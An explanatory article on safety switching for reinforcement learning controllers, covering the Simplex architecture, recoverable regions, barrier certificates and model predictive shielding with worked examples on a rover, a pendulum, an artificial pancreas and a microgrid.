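# Safety switching and retraining for reinforcement learning controllers

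## Learned controllers, backup controllers and the Simplex architecture

A controller is the component of a machine that reads the sensors and computes, many times a second, what the motors, valves or pumps do next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, from equations that describe the machine. Many now also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. Such a network can outperform a hand-written controller, but nobody can confidently predict what it will do in every situation. One response is safety switching, in which the network controls the machine as long as a simple, verified backup controller could still keep it safe. The backup takes over just before that would become impossible. Some designs also retrain the network on the commands that the switch blocked.

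### The control loop and reinforcement learning

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Time is divided into short, equal steps. At each step the controller receives the plant's state, a list of numbers describing its current condition, and returns an action, also called a command or control input. The plant then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated ground rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The rover's state consists of its position, heading, speed and the readings of 32 distance sensors around its rim. Its action is a pair of accelerations, and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

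In reinforcement learning the rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and here the policy is a neural network. After every step the training program computes a reward, a number that scores what just happened. For the rover, Phan and colleagues gave 10,000 for reaching the target and −20,000 for a command that might put the rover beyond the backup's help. Every other step cost 1 plus 20 times the remaining distance to the target, so dawdling was expensive. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

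Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since the future is unknown at the moment of choosing, the algorithms in this field also train a value estimate, which predicts the return to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with better predicted returns.

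A policy that always takes its current best action yields no data about the alternatives, so training adds exploration, typically random noise added to the chosen action. A sample is the record of a single step (state, action, reward, next state). Some algorithms store samples in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The rover's buffer held a million samples.

Whether old samples are usable depends on the algorithm. An on-policy method learns only from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data. An off-policy method can also learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose, or that a different controller chose altogether. The distinction matters for safety switching because, while a backup is driving, the learned controller produces no ordinary experience of its own. Four algorithms appear often in this literature:

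- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and trains a network that outputs one definite action for each state.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy, outputs a probability distribution over actions, and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is on-policy and limits how far any single update can move the policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy and gets a similar restraint more cheaply, by clipping the incentive for large changes.

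### Why a good return does not establish safety

Researchers report return as an average over many runs, which can hide a rare disaster. A controller that reaches its target quickly in 99 runs and crashes in the hundredth may well outscore a cautious one that never crashes. After five million steps of DDPG training, Phan and colleagues tested the rover's learned controller without a backup from 1,000 random starting positions. It reached the target in 865 runs and ran out of time in 35. In the remaining 100, it issued a command after which the backup could not have guaranteed a safe stop, even though training had punished such commands with the −20,000 penalty. Three million more training steps improved the average return by nearly two thirds, from −9,137 to −3,320, but reduced the number of runs with a dangerous command only from 100 to 78.

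Incomplete coverage is part of the reason. In a fixed obstacle field, the rover's position and heading determine its sensor readings, which leaves four numbers free to vary. A grid with a hundred values of each has a hundred million cells, twenty times the number of steps in the original training. A neural network does not need to visit every cell, because it interpolates between the states it has seen, often well. But good interpolation in most places does not show that the network will work in a particular corner next to an obstacle, and a failure in one such corner is enough to cause an accident.

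The simulator is another source of error. Phan and colleagues also trained a controller for an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, and they report that the physiological parameters used in training commonly fit the actual patient poorly. A policy that works very well on the simulated patient can therefore overdose the real one. Physical machines also have problems that don't show up in the simulated return. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list inputs unlike the training data, small deliberate changes to the input that cause confident errors, and the erratic timing of the software and graphics processors on which neural networks usually run, which can make a correct command arrive too late to keep a pendulum upright.

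### Three routes to safety

Researchers have tried to close this gap during training, after training and during operation. Some methods build safety into the training objective, either as a penalty in the reward or as an explicit constraint on how much expected harm a policy may cause. This tends to make the policy safer, but Phan and colleagues point out that Constrained Policy Optimization, a prominent algorithm of this kind, ensures only that the policy approximately satisfies its constraints. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the finished network has a stated property. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues say this is typically intractable for sophisticated controllers. Any retraining also changes the network, so an earlier proof no longer covers it. Safety filters check the network's commands during operation,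 without proving anything about the network itself. Some filters alter a dangerous command by the smallest amount that makes it safe, and others switch the plant to a different controller.

These methods can work together, as they do in the rover, where the penalty acts during training and the backup provides protection afterwards. The run-time check is attractive because engineers can prove that a simple backup behaves well from a known set of states, and that the switch to it comes in time, instead of proving that a large network behaves well everywhere. Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and focus on the system around them. The remaining proof can still be hard. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize the original work on switching and many recent papers for assuming a verified backup and a correct switching test, which they consider very strong assumptions.

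### The Simplex architecture in one run

The best-known design for switching is the Simplex architecture. It combines a learned or otherwise complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple, verified backup controller, and a decision module that selects which of the two acts on the plant at each time step. Some papers call the learned controller the "advanced", "neural" or "nominal" controller, and the backup the "baseline" or "safety" controller.

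Phan and colleagues' rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and its backup controller starts by braking at its maximum rate of 1.6 metres per second squared. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 1.6), or 0.2 metres at top speed. The designers want the rover to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they add 0.01 metres for anything that might protrude undetected between two sensor beams. At top speed, the backup can therefore guarantee a safe stop only if the nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 metres.

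Suppose the rover is driving at top speed straight towards an obstacle and the sensor reads 0.52 metres. The learned controller proposes to keep going. The decision module simulates one time step, in which the rover would cover 0.08 metres, and predicts a reading of 0.44 metres, which is enough to allow the command. At the next step the learned controller proposes full speed again. The simulation now predicts 0.36 metres, so the decision module blocks the command and hands control to the backup controller. The rover brakes from 0.44 metres and stops 0.24 metres from the obstacle. If the command had been allowed, the same braking would have left 0.16 metres, which is inside the margin. The backup controller then turns the rover to a clear heading and drives on until there is enough room to return control to the learned controller.

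The backup therefore takes over while the rover is still at a safe distance from the obstacle. One step later, the rover would still be at a safe distance but could no longer stop in time. Foo's seminar slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, an article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, give the example of a car that brakes just before a wall and still hits it. The decision module has to monitor the edge of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe from then on. That edge lies some way inside the set of states that are safe at the moment.

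### Origins in software upgrades

Simplex predates deep reinforcement learning, and its inventors were worried about the danger of upgrading conventional control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) reports that factories and armed forces were keeping outdated software because replacing it was too dangerous. In one factory, the research department had found a way to improve product yield and shown that it worked on a pilot plant. The improvement never reached the production line because the line manager did not want another change to the control code. The last attempt had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

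The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues saw a paradox in upgrading such a system. With three computers, installing an improved program on one changes nothing because the other two outvote it, while installing it on two brings the system down if the program contains a bug. They instead allowed controllers to issue different commands as long as the plant stayed within agreed limits, and kept a trusted safety controller ready in case it left them. A new program first ran on live inputs while the system monitored its output without using it, and took over only once that output had settled. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged at its base that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and inviting the audience to put bugs into the control program while it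 ran. By their account, such changes could improve the control performance but never degrade it.

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) extended the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films from a plasma. Sha gave it a more general rationale in his 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

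Part of the argument is about how to spend a limited budget. In the model that Foo reproduces from the article, a program's reliability over a fixed period of operation is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. If C = 1 and the total budget is E = 10, one team with the whole budget produces a program with a reliability of about 0.90. Three teams with a third of the budget each produce programs with a reliability of about 0.74, and a majority vote among them reaches only 0.83, even if their faults are independent. The formula is rough and its results are not measurements, but it shows why more versions need not mean more safety. Sha concluded that reliability depends on a simple core that secures the critical functions, whatever the complex part does.

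Sha uses list sorting as an illustration in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast unverified program sorts the list, a small verified one checks the result, and a slow verified program sorts the list instead if the result is wrong or late. Control is harder because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to check where the command would lead. If it might cause instability, the system rejects it, and "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt." His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

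According to Foo's slides, the 2001 article already listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that belong on the high-performance side. The architecture is still used with neural networks, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies it to another kind of plant, systems that combine continuous motion with abrupt changes of mode.

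### The two gaps

In the early designs, as Phan and colleagues recount, a controller that had produced an unrecoverable action (a command that would take the plant out of the recoverable region within one time step) stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is sensible for a software upgrade, because the old program can keep the factory running while an engineer finds the bug in the new one. It suits a learned controller on a rover much less well. The network may be right almost everywhere and wrong beside one obstacle, but if it is disabled for the rest of the trip, the rover has to rely on a backup controller that is mainly good at stopping, and may not finish.

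Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture addresses when to return control to the learned controller and how to correct that controller after it fails, both of which traditional Simplex leaves out. Returning control too early makes the two controllers alternate in quick succession, and returning it too late wastes the performance that justified the learned controller. Traditional Simplex treats the learned controller as a black box, so the controller returns unchanged and will propose the same bad command from the same state. Phan and colleagues keep the network running in shadow mode while the backup controls the plant, recording what the network would have done, and retrain it on those records before it takes over again.

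Phan and colleagues have a stronger claim to novelty for retraining the controller than for returning control to it. They cite three earlier papers that at least touch on returning control, including one that develops a general method, but they report no earlier technique for correcting the failed controller. Nesti and colleagues return control to a neural network on a physical pendulum and a physical rover whenever their monitor indicates that it is safe, without having to retrain the network first. Phan and colleagues argue that returning control makes more sense once the controller has changed. Their shadow mode also has a precedent in the 1995 upgrade procedure, in which engineers ran a new program on live data with its output disconnected and waited for the output to settle. The Neural Simplex Architecture uses the disconnected output as training data.

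## Recoverable states and unrecoverable actions

The decision module blocks a command when the backup might not be able to handle the result, and the retraining program penalises the network for the same command. Both therefore need a precise definition of what the backup can handle.

### The definition

Write f(s, a) for the state that follows one time step after action a in state s, β(s) for the command that the backup gives in state s, and U for the set of unsafe states. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states with two properties:

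- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well;
- R contains no state from U.

The first property means that the backup never drives the plant out of R. It constrains only one step, but it applies again at every later state, so it covers the whole future. A largest such set always exists, because the union of two sets with these properties also has them. If the plant has no randomness, R is the set of all states from which the backup could stay in control forever without reaching U.

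An action a is unrecoverable in state s if f(s, a) lies outside R. The switching condition must be true for every unrecoverable action, but it may also be true for harmless ones.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) requires only a set of safe states within which the backup keeps the plant, not the largest such set. For a pendulum, even the single state in which the pole stands upright and motionless would qualify. A plant outside such a set may therefore still be recoverable.

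The literature uses "recoverable" and "unrecoverable" loosely. Phan and colleagues' introduction calls an action unrecoverable if it leads to a state from which the backup "is not guaranteed to preserve safety", a weaker condition than their formal definition requires. Maderbacher and colleagues use "recoverable region" both for all the states from which the backup can succeed and for the states that their verification has proved safe. Calling the proved states the certified region avoids this confusion. According to the model, the backup will fail if the plant leaves the recoverable region, but it may still succeed outside the certified region, where nobody has shown that it will. A decision module can test only for what somebody has proved or computed, so many of the "unrecoverable actions" in published results are really exits from a certified region.

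### The rover

Phan and colleagues' rover is a disc with a radius of 0.1 metres that can only move forwards. It starts at a random point in a square 10 metres across, with the target in the middle and 12 round obstacles, each at least 0.25 metres in radius. Its distance sensors can see 2 metres. Since the backup begins by braking, the test for recoverability is a minimum clearance in metres:

smallest sensor reading ≥ 0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01

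The first and last terms are the fixed safety and sensor margins, so only the braking distance changes with speed. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the required clearance is 0.41 metres. Halving the speed quarters the braking distance to 0.05 metres and reduces the required clearance to 0.26 metres. A rover 0.3 metres from an obstacle therefore passes the test at half speed but fails it at full speed. Because recoverability depends on the whole state, a map of safe positions cannot represent it.

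The formula is conservative because it uses the smallest reading in any direction. If the rover were driving at full speed alongside a wall 0.3 metres away, it could brake and stop without getting any closer to the wall, yet the formula requires 0.41 metres. Even in this simple case, the certified region is smaller than the recoverable region.

### Unsafe, unrecoverable and irreversible

A rover 0.15 metres from an obstacle is in an unsafe state because it has broken the 0.2-metre limit. A rover heading straight for a wall at top speed from 0.36 metres away is in a safe but unrecoverable state, because braking would leave it 0.16 metres from the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction between a constraint set, which is defined without regard to the limits of the control system, and a safe set, whose definition includes them.

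An action can be unrecoverable without being irreversible, and vice versa. The rover that stops 0.16 metres from the wall has violated its safety limit, but it can turn around and drive away with no lasting effect. An insulin dose is irreversible because nobody can remove it from the patient, yet most doses are harmless and many are necessary.

Some states are also unrecoverable for a backup that brakes but recoverable for one that swerves. Suppose the rover is travelling at top speed along a line that passes 0.5 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres, and is 0.35 metres short of the closest point. The gap between the rover and the obstacle is 0.26 metres. If the rover brakes in a straight line, it stops 0.17 metres from the obstacle, which is too close. If it uses the same acceleration to turn away at constant speed, it follows an arc with a radius of 0.4 metres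 and stays at least about 0.22 metres away, which is far enough.

The set of states from which at least one controller could keep the plant safe forever is the viability kernel. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes it as the largest achievable safe set. Better backups can extend the recoverable region towards the edge of the kernel but never past it. The sets are nested:

certified region ⊆ recoverable region ⊆ viability kernel ⊆ safe states

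Only the last boundary can be observed from the plant's current state. The others depend on predictions, and the first also depends on the quality of a proof.

### The inverted pendulum

In Phan and colleagues' second plant, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a motorised cart. The state x lists the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's tilt θ from the vertical and the speed ω at which the tilt is changing. The action is the motor voltage, which can't exceed 4.95 volts in either direction. The cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its track and below 1 metre per second, and the pole must stay within 15 degrees of upright. The backup's command is a weighted sum of the four state variables:

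voltage = 0.41p + 7.24v + 18.63θ + 3.67ω

There is no simple braking distance here. Instead, the designers use an optimisation method that computes the weights together with a 4 × 4 matrix P, and the certified region is the set of states for which

xᵀPx ≤ 1

The left-hand side is a number computed from squares and products of the state variables. It is zero when the pole stands upright and motionless at the centre of the track, and it grows as the state moves away from that condition. The states with a value of at most 1 form a four-dimensional ellipsoid. The optimisation guarantees that all of these states respect the limits, and that the value never rises from below 1 to above 1 under the backup.

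If all the other variables are zero, only the angle entry of P matters, and it is 33.93. The condition becomes 33.93θ² ≤ 1, so the certified region ends at 0.172 radians, or 9.8 degrees, although the safety limit is 15 degrees. With the cart at rest in the centre, a pole 8 degrees from upright scores 1.43 if it is falling at 0.5 radians per second, which is outside the region, and 0.31 if it is swinging back at that speed, which is inside. The ellipsoid reaches 15 degrees only for a pole that is already swinging back at about 1.3 radians per second.

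An action can therefore count as unrecoverable even if it would not lead to an accident. A motionless pole at 12 degrees scores 1.49, so the decision module would block any command that led there. But in the linear equations that Phan and colleagues use, the same backup rights this pole with a peak of about 4.2 volts and a cart speed of about 0.6 metres per second, well within the limits. Their appendix calls the ellipsoid the recoverable region, but by their formal definition it is only a certified part of that region.

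*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for the loss. The ellipsoid excludes every state in which the backup would reach the voltage limit, even if the backup would still succeed at full voltage, and its fixed shape cuts off recoverable states in the corners. The paper's remedy lets the plant leave the ellipsoid if a quick calculation shows that the backup will bring it back without breaking a limit. On a pendulum with limited voltage, this enlarged the region open to the complex controller by 227 percent. The largest possible gain, estimated from simulations, was 247 percent, so the remedy restored most of the recoverable states that the ellipsoid had excluded.

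*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that a region that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the decision module switch early and lose performance. Because the first error is much more serious, designers who are unsure of the boundary have good reason to make the region too small.

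### The artificial pancreas

The third plant is a patient with type 1 diabetes between meals. The controller sets the rate u at which a pump delivers insulin. The state contains the deviation G of blood glucose from a reference of 7.8 millimoles per litre, the concentration I of insulin in the blood and the amount x of insulin that is still under the skin. Phan and colleagues use three equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change and the other letters are positive constants that differ from patient to patient:

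Ġ = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃

İ = −kₑI + (kₐ/V_I)x

ẋ = −kₐx + u

Insulin goes in under the skin, passes gradually into the blood and only then lowers glucose. The safe range for glucose is 4 to 11 millimoles per litre, and falling below it is a more urgent danger than rising above it. The controller cannot remove insulin or add sugar, so the backup can only stop the pump.

Recoverability then depends on the insulin already given. If two patients both have a glucose level of 6, stopping the pump is enough for one with almost no insulin left under the skin, but one who has just received a large dose may still drop below 4. The decision module therefore simulates the patient forward with the pump off (u = 0) and treats the state as recoverable if G never falls below −3.8, which corresponds to a glucose level of 4.

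Phan and colleagues stop this simulation when glucose begins to rise, reasoning that it has then reached its minimum. This works if glucose is falling at the start, but not always otherwise. Suppose glucose is already rising when the pump delivers a large dose. The dose takes time to reach the blood, so glucose is still rising at the next step, and the simulation ends before the dose makes it fall. The test as they describe it can therefore miss a dangerous dose. To catch such a dose, the simulation would have to continue until the insulin under the skin and in the blood could no longer push glucose below the limit.

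The recoverable region also depends on which states count as unsafe. The recoverability test ignores high glucose, so "recoverable" in this plant means only that glucose will not fall too low. The test has to ignore high glucose because, with the pump off, the insulin eventually disappears and G settles at p₃/p₁. If that value is above a given patient's upper limit and high glucose counted as unsafe, the backup would fail from every starting state and the recoverable region would be empty.

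### Disturbances, poor backups and delayed harm

The definition assumes that a state and an action determine the next state. Phan and colleagues write that their approach works equally well for plants with uncertain or random behaviour, but the definition has to change. If disturbances are bounded, R must contain every state that could follow a backup command. For example, if the rover's brakes deliver between 1.2 and 1.6 metres per second squared, the designers must plan for 1.2, which raises the braking distance at top speed to 0.27 metres and the required clearance to 0.48 metres. For linear plants such as the pendulum, *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) describes how to compute an ellipsoid and a control law that keeps the plant inside it under any disturbance of bounded size.

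Sensor errors require similar caution, because the plant may be in any of several states that fit the readings. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) plans the ordinary motion so that a fallback can always reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite both estimation errors and disturbances.

Unbounded noise is harder to handle. If the noise is normally distributed, a large enough disturbance is possible in any state, so usually no state is recoverable with certainty. Designers then have to settle for a probability of avoiding failure over a stated period. The period matters as much as the probability, because a one-in-a-million risk of failure per step, at ten steps a second, adds up to a 58 percent chance of failure within a day.

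With a poor backup, the definition still works, but its results can mislead. If the pendulum's backup switched off the motor, almost any tilt would be unrecoverable, and the backup would cause constant switching even with a competent learned controller. A backup can also be good in one setting and nearly useless in another. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot in a corridor where an obstacle as wide as the corridor moves at twice the robot's top speed. Braking to a stop, which protects the rover among fixed obstacles, would get this robot run over, so the paper's backup drives it into a side pocket to wait.

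In their highway simulation, the car's own lane is clear, another vehicle occupies the next lane, and the backup is a change to the empty lane beyond it. Even with this sensible backup, two of the three safety filters change lanes unnecessarily, because they check only whether the lane change is still possible, either immediately or after one short interval. The third also considers driving straight on for a while and changing lanes later. A state outside the recoverable region can thus be harmless if the learned controller is already bringing the plant back into it. The one-step definition does not account for this, because it assumes that the backup takes over at the next step.

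In principle, the definition accounts for harm that comes many steps later, because it covers one step of the action followed by indefinitely many steps of the backup. A dose that will cause low glucose in two hours is therefore unrecoverable when the pump delivers it. This requires the state to include whatever carries the delayed effect. Phan and colleagues assume that the controller can observe all three variables of the pancreas model. A controller that received only the current glucose level could not distinguish between the two patients with a level of 6.

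Delayed effects also make it harder to assign blame. If ten moderate doses in a row bring a patient to the edge of the recoverable region and an eleventh takes them out of it, only the eleventh is unrecoverable, though it may be no larger than the others. The definition identifies the last moment when the backup could still have helped, which may come well after the first mistake. It also does not cover any harm that the designers left out of U, such as years of slightly raised glucose.

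### Relative to a backup, a model and a time step

Whether an action is unrecoverable therefore depends on the backup as well as on the command and the state. Replacing the rover's braking backup with one that can swerve makes some of its unrecoverable actions recoverable. Maderbacher and colleagues extend the backup while the plant is running. If their system cannot prove that the backup is safe from a new state, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the known region and adds that sequence to the backup. Jäger and colleagues keep several backups for the same robot, because one may be able to recover from states that another cannot.

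The decision module predicts with the model, so an error in the model can make its predictions wrong. For example, the designers might enter a braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared when the floor allows only 1.2. A rover heading straight for an obstacle at top speed from between 0.41 and 0.46 metres away would then pass the test, but would stop less than 0.2 metres from the obstacle when it braked. The module would record no unrecoverable action in any of these cases.

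The time step affects which actions are recoverable, even when the backup and the model are both correct. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a rover moving at top speed 0.44 metres from a wall becomes unrecoverable if it keeps going. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the same command leaves a clearance of 0.424 metres, and the decision module can allow it because it can intervene again much sooner. The time step can also affect the backup, since a control law that stabilises a plant at one sampling rate may fail at a slower one. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* therefore designs a separate backup for each sampling period.

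## Switching to the backup and handing control back

An ideal switching condition would block every unrecoverable action and nothing else. Practical conditions also block some harmless actions. They differ in how many harmless actions they block, how much computation they need at each step, and how much the designers must prove in advance.

Most switching methods share one safety argument. Suppose the plant is in the certified region. If the learned controller's command passes the test, the next state is in the region too. If the command fails, the backup acts instead, and the designers have proved that the backup keeps the plant in the region. Either way, the next state is in the region, so the same argument applies at the next step.

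### Three one-step tests

The crudest of the three tests Phan and colleagues list shrinks the certified region by the largest movement possible in one time step. The backup takes over whenever the plant is outside the smaller region, regardless of what the learned controller proposes. Their rover covers at most 0.08 metres per step, so at top speed the required clearance rises from 0.41 to 0.49 metres. If the rover is 0.44 metres from an obstacle at that speed, the test blocks even a command to brake at full power.

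Simulating one step is more precise. If the learned controller proposes full braking at 0.44 metres, the simulation predicts a speed of 0.64 metres per second and a sensor reading of 0.368 metres. The required clearance at that speed is 0.338 metres, so the decision module allows the command. Phan and colleagues use this test for the rover, but the test needs a model that predicts the next state exactly.

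Without such a model, the decision module can compute the set of all states the plant might reach in one step, and block the command if any of them lies outside the certified region. Suppose uneven ground makes the rover cover between 0.07 and 0.09 metres per step at top speed. From 0.495 metres, a simulation based on the average distance predicts 0.415 metres, so a module relying on it would let the rover keep going. But the actual reading could be anywhere from 0.405 to 0.425 metres, and the lowest of these values are too close. Computing such sets can be slow for plants with many variables or complicated equations.

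A test that checks only the end of the step can also miss an accident in the middle of it. A fast vehicle might clip a thin post and be clear of it by the next sample. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the switching condition to be true if the command could lead to an unsafe state at any time during the step or an unrecoverable state at the end.

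### Barrier certificates and the microgrid

Damare and colleagues avoid computing sets of reachable states by using a barrier certificate, a function h that assigns a number to every state. By their definition, h is negative in unsafe states and non-negative in safe ones, and under the backup controller its rate of change satisfies

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. If σ(h) = 2h, for example, h may fall by at most 2 per second when its value is 1, and by at most 0.2 per second when its value is 0.1. At zero it may not fall at all. The plant can approach the boundary, but the backup never takes it across.

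This definition is too strict if taken literally. If h were non-negative in every safe state, the backup could save the plant from practically all of them, and the gap between safe and recoverable states would disappear. For the safety argument to hold, h only has to be negative in every unsafe state. It may also be negative in some safe states, and the states with positive h then form the certified region. The pendulum's ellipsoid fits this looser definition with h(x) = 1 − xᵀPx, which is negative for a motionless pole at 12 degrees even though that state is safe. Damare and colleagues also find their certificates by starting with a small region and enlarging it within the safety limits.

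Damare and colleagues simulate a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators and consumers that can run connected to the main grid or separately. Their three configurations are solar panels with a grid connection, solar panels and a diesel generator without one, and solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery without one. The controller operates the inverter that converts the panels' direct current into alternating current. A standard change of coordinates turns the alternating voltage into steady components, and safety requires the main component to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts, or between about 466 and 494 volts. Each time step lasts 3.2 milliseconds.

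The backup is a droop controller, a long-established design in power engineering. It adjusts the voltage in proportion to the difference between the intended and actual reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing useful work. The learned controller is a neural network that Damare and colleagues trained with DDPG on a million simulated steps.

To test a command u in state x, the decision module predicts h one time step ahead with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates a quantity from its current value and its rates of change. If η is the length of the step and h′, h″ and so on are the successive time derivatives of h under the command, the prediction is

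ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h′(x, u)·η + h″(x, u)·η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾(x, u)·ηⁿ/n!

The terms left out cause an error, which is at most

λ(u) = the maximum of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(x, u)|·ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all states within the operating limits

The operating limits are upper and lower bounds on each state variable. The backup takes over if either

- ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or
- x is so close to an operating limit that some variable could cross it within one step.

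As an invented example of the first part of the test, suppose n = 1, h is currently 0.05 and the proposed command makes h fall at 12 per second. The predicted value of h after 3.2 milliseconds is 0.05 − 0.0384 = 0.0116. If the second derivative never exceeds 2,000 within the operating limits, the error is at most 0.0102. The difference is 0.0014, so the command narrowly passes this part.

The second part is necessary because the error bound applies only inside the operating limits. If the voltage left that range during the step, the second derivative could exceed 2,000 and the margin of 0.0014 would no longer be valid. Checking only the operating limits is not enough, because a state can be within all of them and still be unrecoverable. The proof of the test has two corresponding cases. If the plant is far enough from the operating limits, the error bound is valid and the predicted h determines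 whether the backup takes over. Otherwise, the backup takes over regardless of the prediction.

Damare and colleagues' proof has a gap. They treat the predicted value of h at the end of the step, minus the error, as a lower bound on h throughout the step. This is wrong if, for example, h is rising, because it is then lower at the start. A rise from a positive value is harmless, but h could also dip below zero and recover before the end of the step, and the test as written would allow a command that caused this. Such a dip may be unlikely within 3.2 milliseconds, and the decision module could rule it out by using the lowest predicted value over the whole step.

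Each step takes little computation because the certificates are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms for the three configurations, and the designers compute the error formulas in advance. The test is also not very conservative. With a controller that kept raising the voltage, the switch happened about three steps before a violation would have occurred.

In the experiments, the neural network ran on a separate computer. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the time step, so every command arrived one step late. The decision module and the backup ran inside the simulator, without this delay. The module tests each command against the plant's current state, so even a late command must pass the test for the state in which it would act.

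### Neural networks as certificates

The optimisation that Damare and colleagues use to find their certificates works only for plants whose equations are polynomials, or can be rewritten as such. A neural network can represent a certificate for other plants, but its training proves nothing, so a separate program has to verify it. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a small network V with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The sign is reversed, so the certified region consists of the states with V(x) ≤ 0. The verification program checks two properties over the whole range of states:

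- every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is safe;
- from every such state, one step of the backup leads to another state with V ≤ 0.

If a check fails, the program returns a state that violates one of the properties, and training continues with that state. The paper's main contribution is a better way to find such violations. Earlier methods search for single bad states, whereas Clement and colleagues identify whole regions of bad states and draw many training examples from each region.

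At run time, the decision module predicts the next state and allows the command if V is at most zero in that state. Clement and colleagues estimated how much of the recoverable region their certificates cover by simulating the backup for 100 steps from random states. The average share was 97 percent for a pendulum with two state variables and 95 percent for a vehicle with three. It fell to 70 percent for a robot arm, 62 percent for a model racing car and 45 percent for a pole on a cart, so the filter would treat more than half of the recoverable states on the cart as unrecoverable.

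The verification covers a fixed backup controller acting on a neural network's approximation of the plant. It does not cover the real car, and the safety theorem assumes that the approximation is exact throughout the certified region. The verified model also keeps the width of the free corridor constant, although the width changes on a track with obstacles.

Clement and colleagues tested the filter in a physics simulator on five runs with random obstacles and disturbances. The nominal controller, which was hand-designed, crashed in all five and the backup alone crashed in four, but the two together never crashed. The backup can fail alone because it only steers towards the middle of the corridor, and its proof applies only from states in the certified region. In the combined system, the nominal controller follows a planned path around the obstacles, and the filter intervened in 58 percent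 of steps on average. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified region or the car exceeded its operating limits. This braking was not part of the verified backup, so the five runs tested the certificate and the extra braking together. The same certificate was later used on a physical car, which drove around six obstacles on a track that the designers had not used before.

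### Simulating the backup

Another approach is to simulate the backup from the state a command would lead to and check whether it succeeds, as the pancreas test does. The general version is called model predictive shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced it for plants whose equations are known and contain no randomness.

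Shielding needs a terminal set, a usually small set of states in which the designers have proved that the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For a pole on a cart, this might be a narrow range around the upright position. At each step, the decision module

1. predicts the state to which the learned controller's command would lead;
2. simulates the backup from there for up to N steps;
3. allows the command if the backup reaches the terminal set without passing through an unsafe state, and otherwise uses the backup.

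Computing time grows in proportion to N. If the simulation takes too long, the module can stop it and block the command. This is safe because an earlier simulation has shown that the backup can handle the current state.

Bastani uses simulation because proving safety from every state in advance quickly becomes impractical. For a car, a proof would have to include every possible arrangement of walls, buildings and trees in the state, while a simulation only has to deal with the obstacles that are actually there. Only the part of the backup that holds the plant in the terminal set has to be verified. The part that drives the plant there needs no proof, because the decision module checks its success each time, and Bastani proposes training it with reinforcement learning. If this part performs poorly, the module blocks more commands, but the plant stays safe.

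Shielding always tests a switch to the backup after one step. A related method, gatekeeper, simulates the learned controller for different lengths of time, each followed by the backup, and selects the longest period for which the whole trajectory is safe and ends in the terminal set. The learned controller keeps control as long as some period greater than zero meets these conditions.

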